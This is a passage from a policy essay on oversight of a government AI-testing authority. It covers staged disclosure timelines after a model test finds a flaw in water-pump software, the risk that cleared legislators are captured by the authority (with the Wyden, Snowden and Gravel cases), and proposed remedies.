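| 1 | The pump software's maker, the national cybersecurity agency and Larkfield | The maker gets the flaw, Larkfield gets the test result, and the agency gets both | The legislature can dismiss the authority's head |
| 2 | The public | Numbered fingerprints of the sealed report and its technical annex | The inspector general can report a missing entry |
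| 7 | Cleared legislators | A summary, with the full report in a secure room | The legislature can cut the budget or dismiss the head |
| 30 | The water companies | The fix, and an order to install it | The water regulator can fine companies that ignore it |
| 60 | The public | What the model did, how the authority responded, and the dates | A court can order release if anyone applies |
| 90 | The public | The outside evaluator's own report | A court can stop the authority from blocking it |
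| 730 | The public | The technical annex, unless a judge extends the secrecy | A court can order release |

On day 2, the public can't tell that anything is wrong, because the authority posts a fingerprint for every test, whatever the result. If it posted them only for alarming results, thieves could infer from each new entry that some company had a model worth stealing.

Now suppose the head of the authority worries about a false alarm and doesn't tell the software's maker until day 20. The inspector general sees the gap in the log and reports it, and the legislators question the head in a closed session. They might decide that some checking was reasonable and only issue a reprimand. Voters learn of the delay when the authority publishes its main report, which has to include the dates. Both the warning and the dates still arrive sooner than they did in the Medicare case.

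On day 55, Larkfield asks the court for six more months of secrecy because the story would spoil its product launch. The judge asks what harm publication would do to the water supply. By then 388 of the 400 companies have installed the fix, so the judge grants two more weeks of secrecy for the other 12 to install it and refuses the rest of the request.

On day 74 the authority publishes the main report, and a student confirms that its fingerprint matches. She still doesn't know whether the testers missed a second, more dangerous skill. The outside evaluator, who tested the same model, is the person most likely to tell her.

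### What if the overseers can't speak, or don't want to?

The strongest objection to this is that the cleared overseers would end up protecting the authority. They would depend on it for information, spend years with its staff, and get the blame if a secret leaked. Some would hope for a job at an AI company. Even an honest overseer who discovered something terrible couldn't tell voters what it was, so voters couldn't act on it.

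At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew this was false, but he couldn't say so without revealing the secret. The public found out in June, from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had illegally copied and leaked. Two years later, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records.

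Wyden's case is hard to dismiss because the cleared legislators knew about the programme for years and most of them went along with it. Congress changed course only after the public learned about it.

One option is to give cleared legislators the right to publish a fixed sentence, such as "I have seen the evidence on finding 41, and the authority's public statement about it is misleading." This would reveal no technical detail, but it would give journalists and courts a reason to press for disclosure. Senator Ron Wyden did roughly this in 2011, when he warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was interpreting a surveillance law. His warning achieved little because nobody had to respond. A formal statement should therefore require a response, such as a court hearing within two weeks on whether to publish the evidence.

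Legislators are sometimes freer to disclose secrets than they think. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee, and the Supreme Court confirmed that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for it. Few legislators have done the same, partly because a committee can remove a member who leaks. Such disclosure is also a poor safeguard when the secrets include information like model weights, because one reckless senator could do permanent damage.

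Capture of the overseers is harder to fix than silence. It would help if the opposition party chaired the committee, its members rotated, and it had money for technical staff who don't come from the companies. Random samples also help, because the authority can't choose which documents a friendly overseer sees. The fixed release dates are probably the best protection, as long as they cover the overseers' own votes and minutes. A legislator has more reason to challenge the authority if she knows that voters will be able to read her decisions two years later.

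Releasing information later cannot fix a mistake that nobody can undo. If captured overseers accept that a model is safe, and it then helps somebody start an epidemic, voters can punish them only afterwards. Before the authority approves a model that could cause such harm, it should have to publish its conclusion and reasoning, without instructions for causing the harm, early enough for outside scientists to object.
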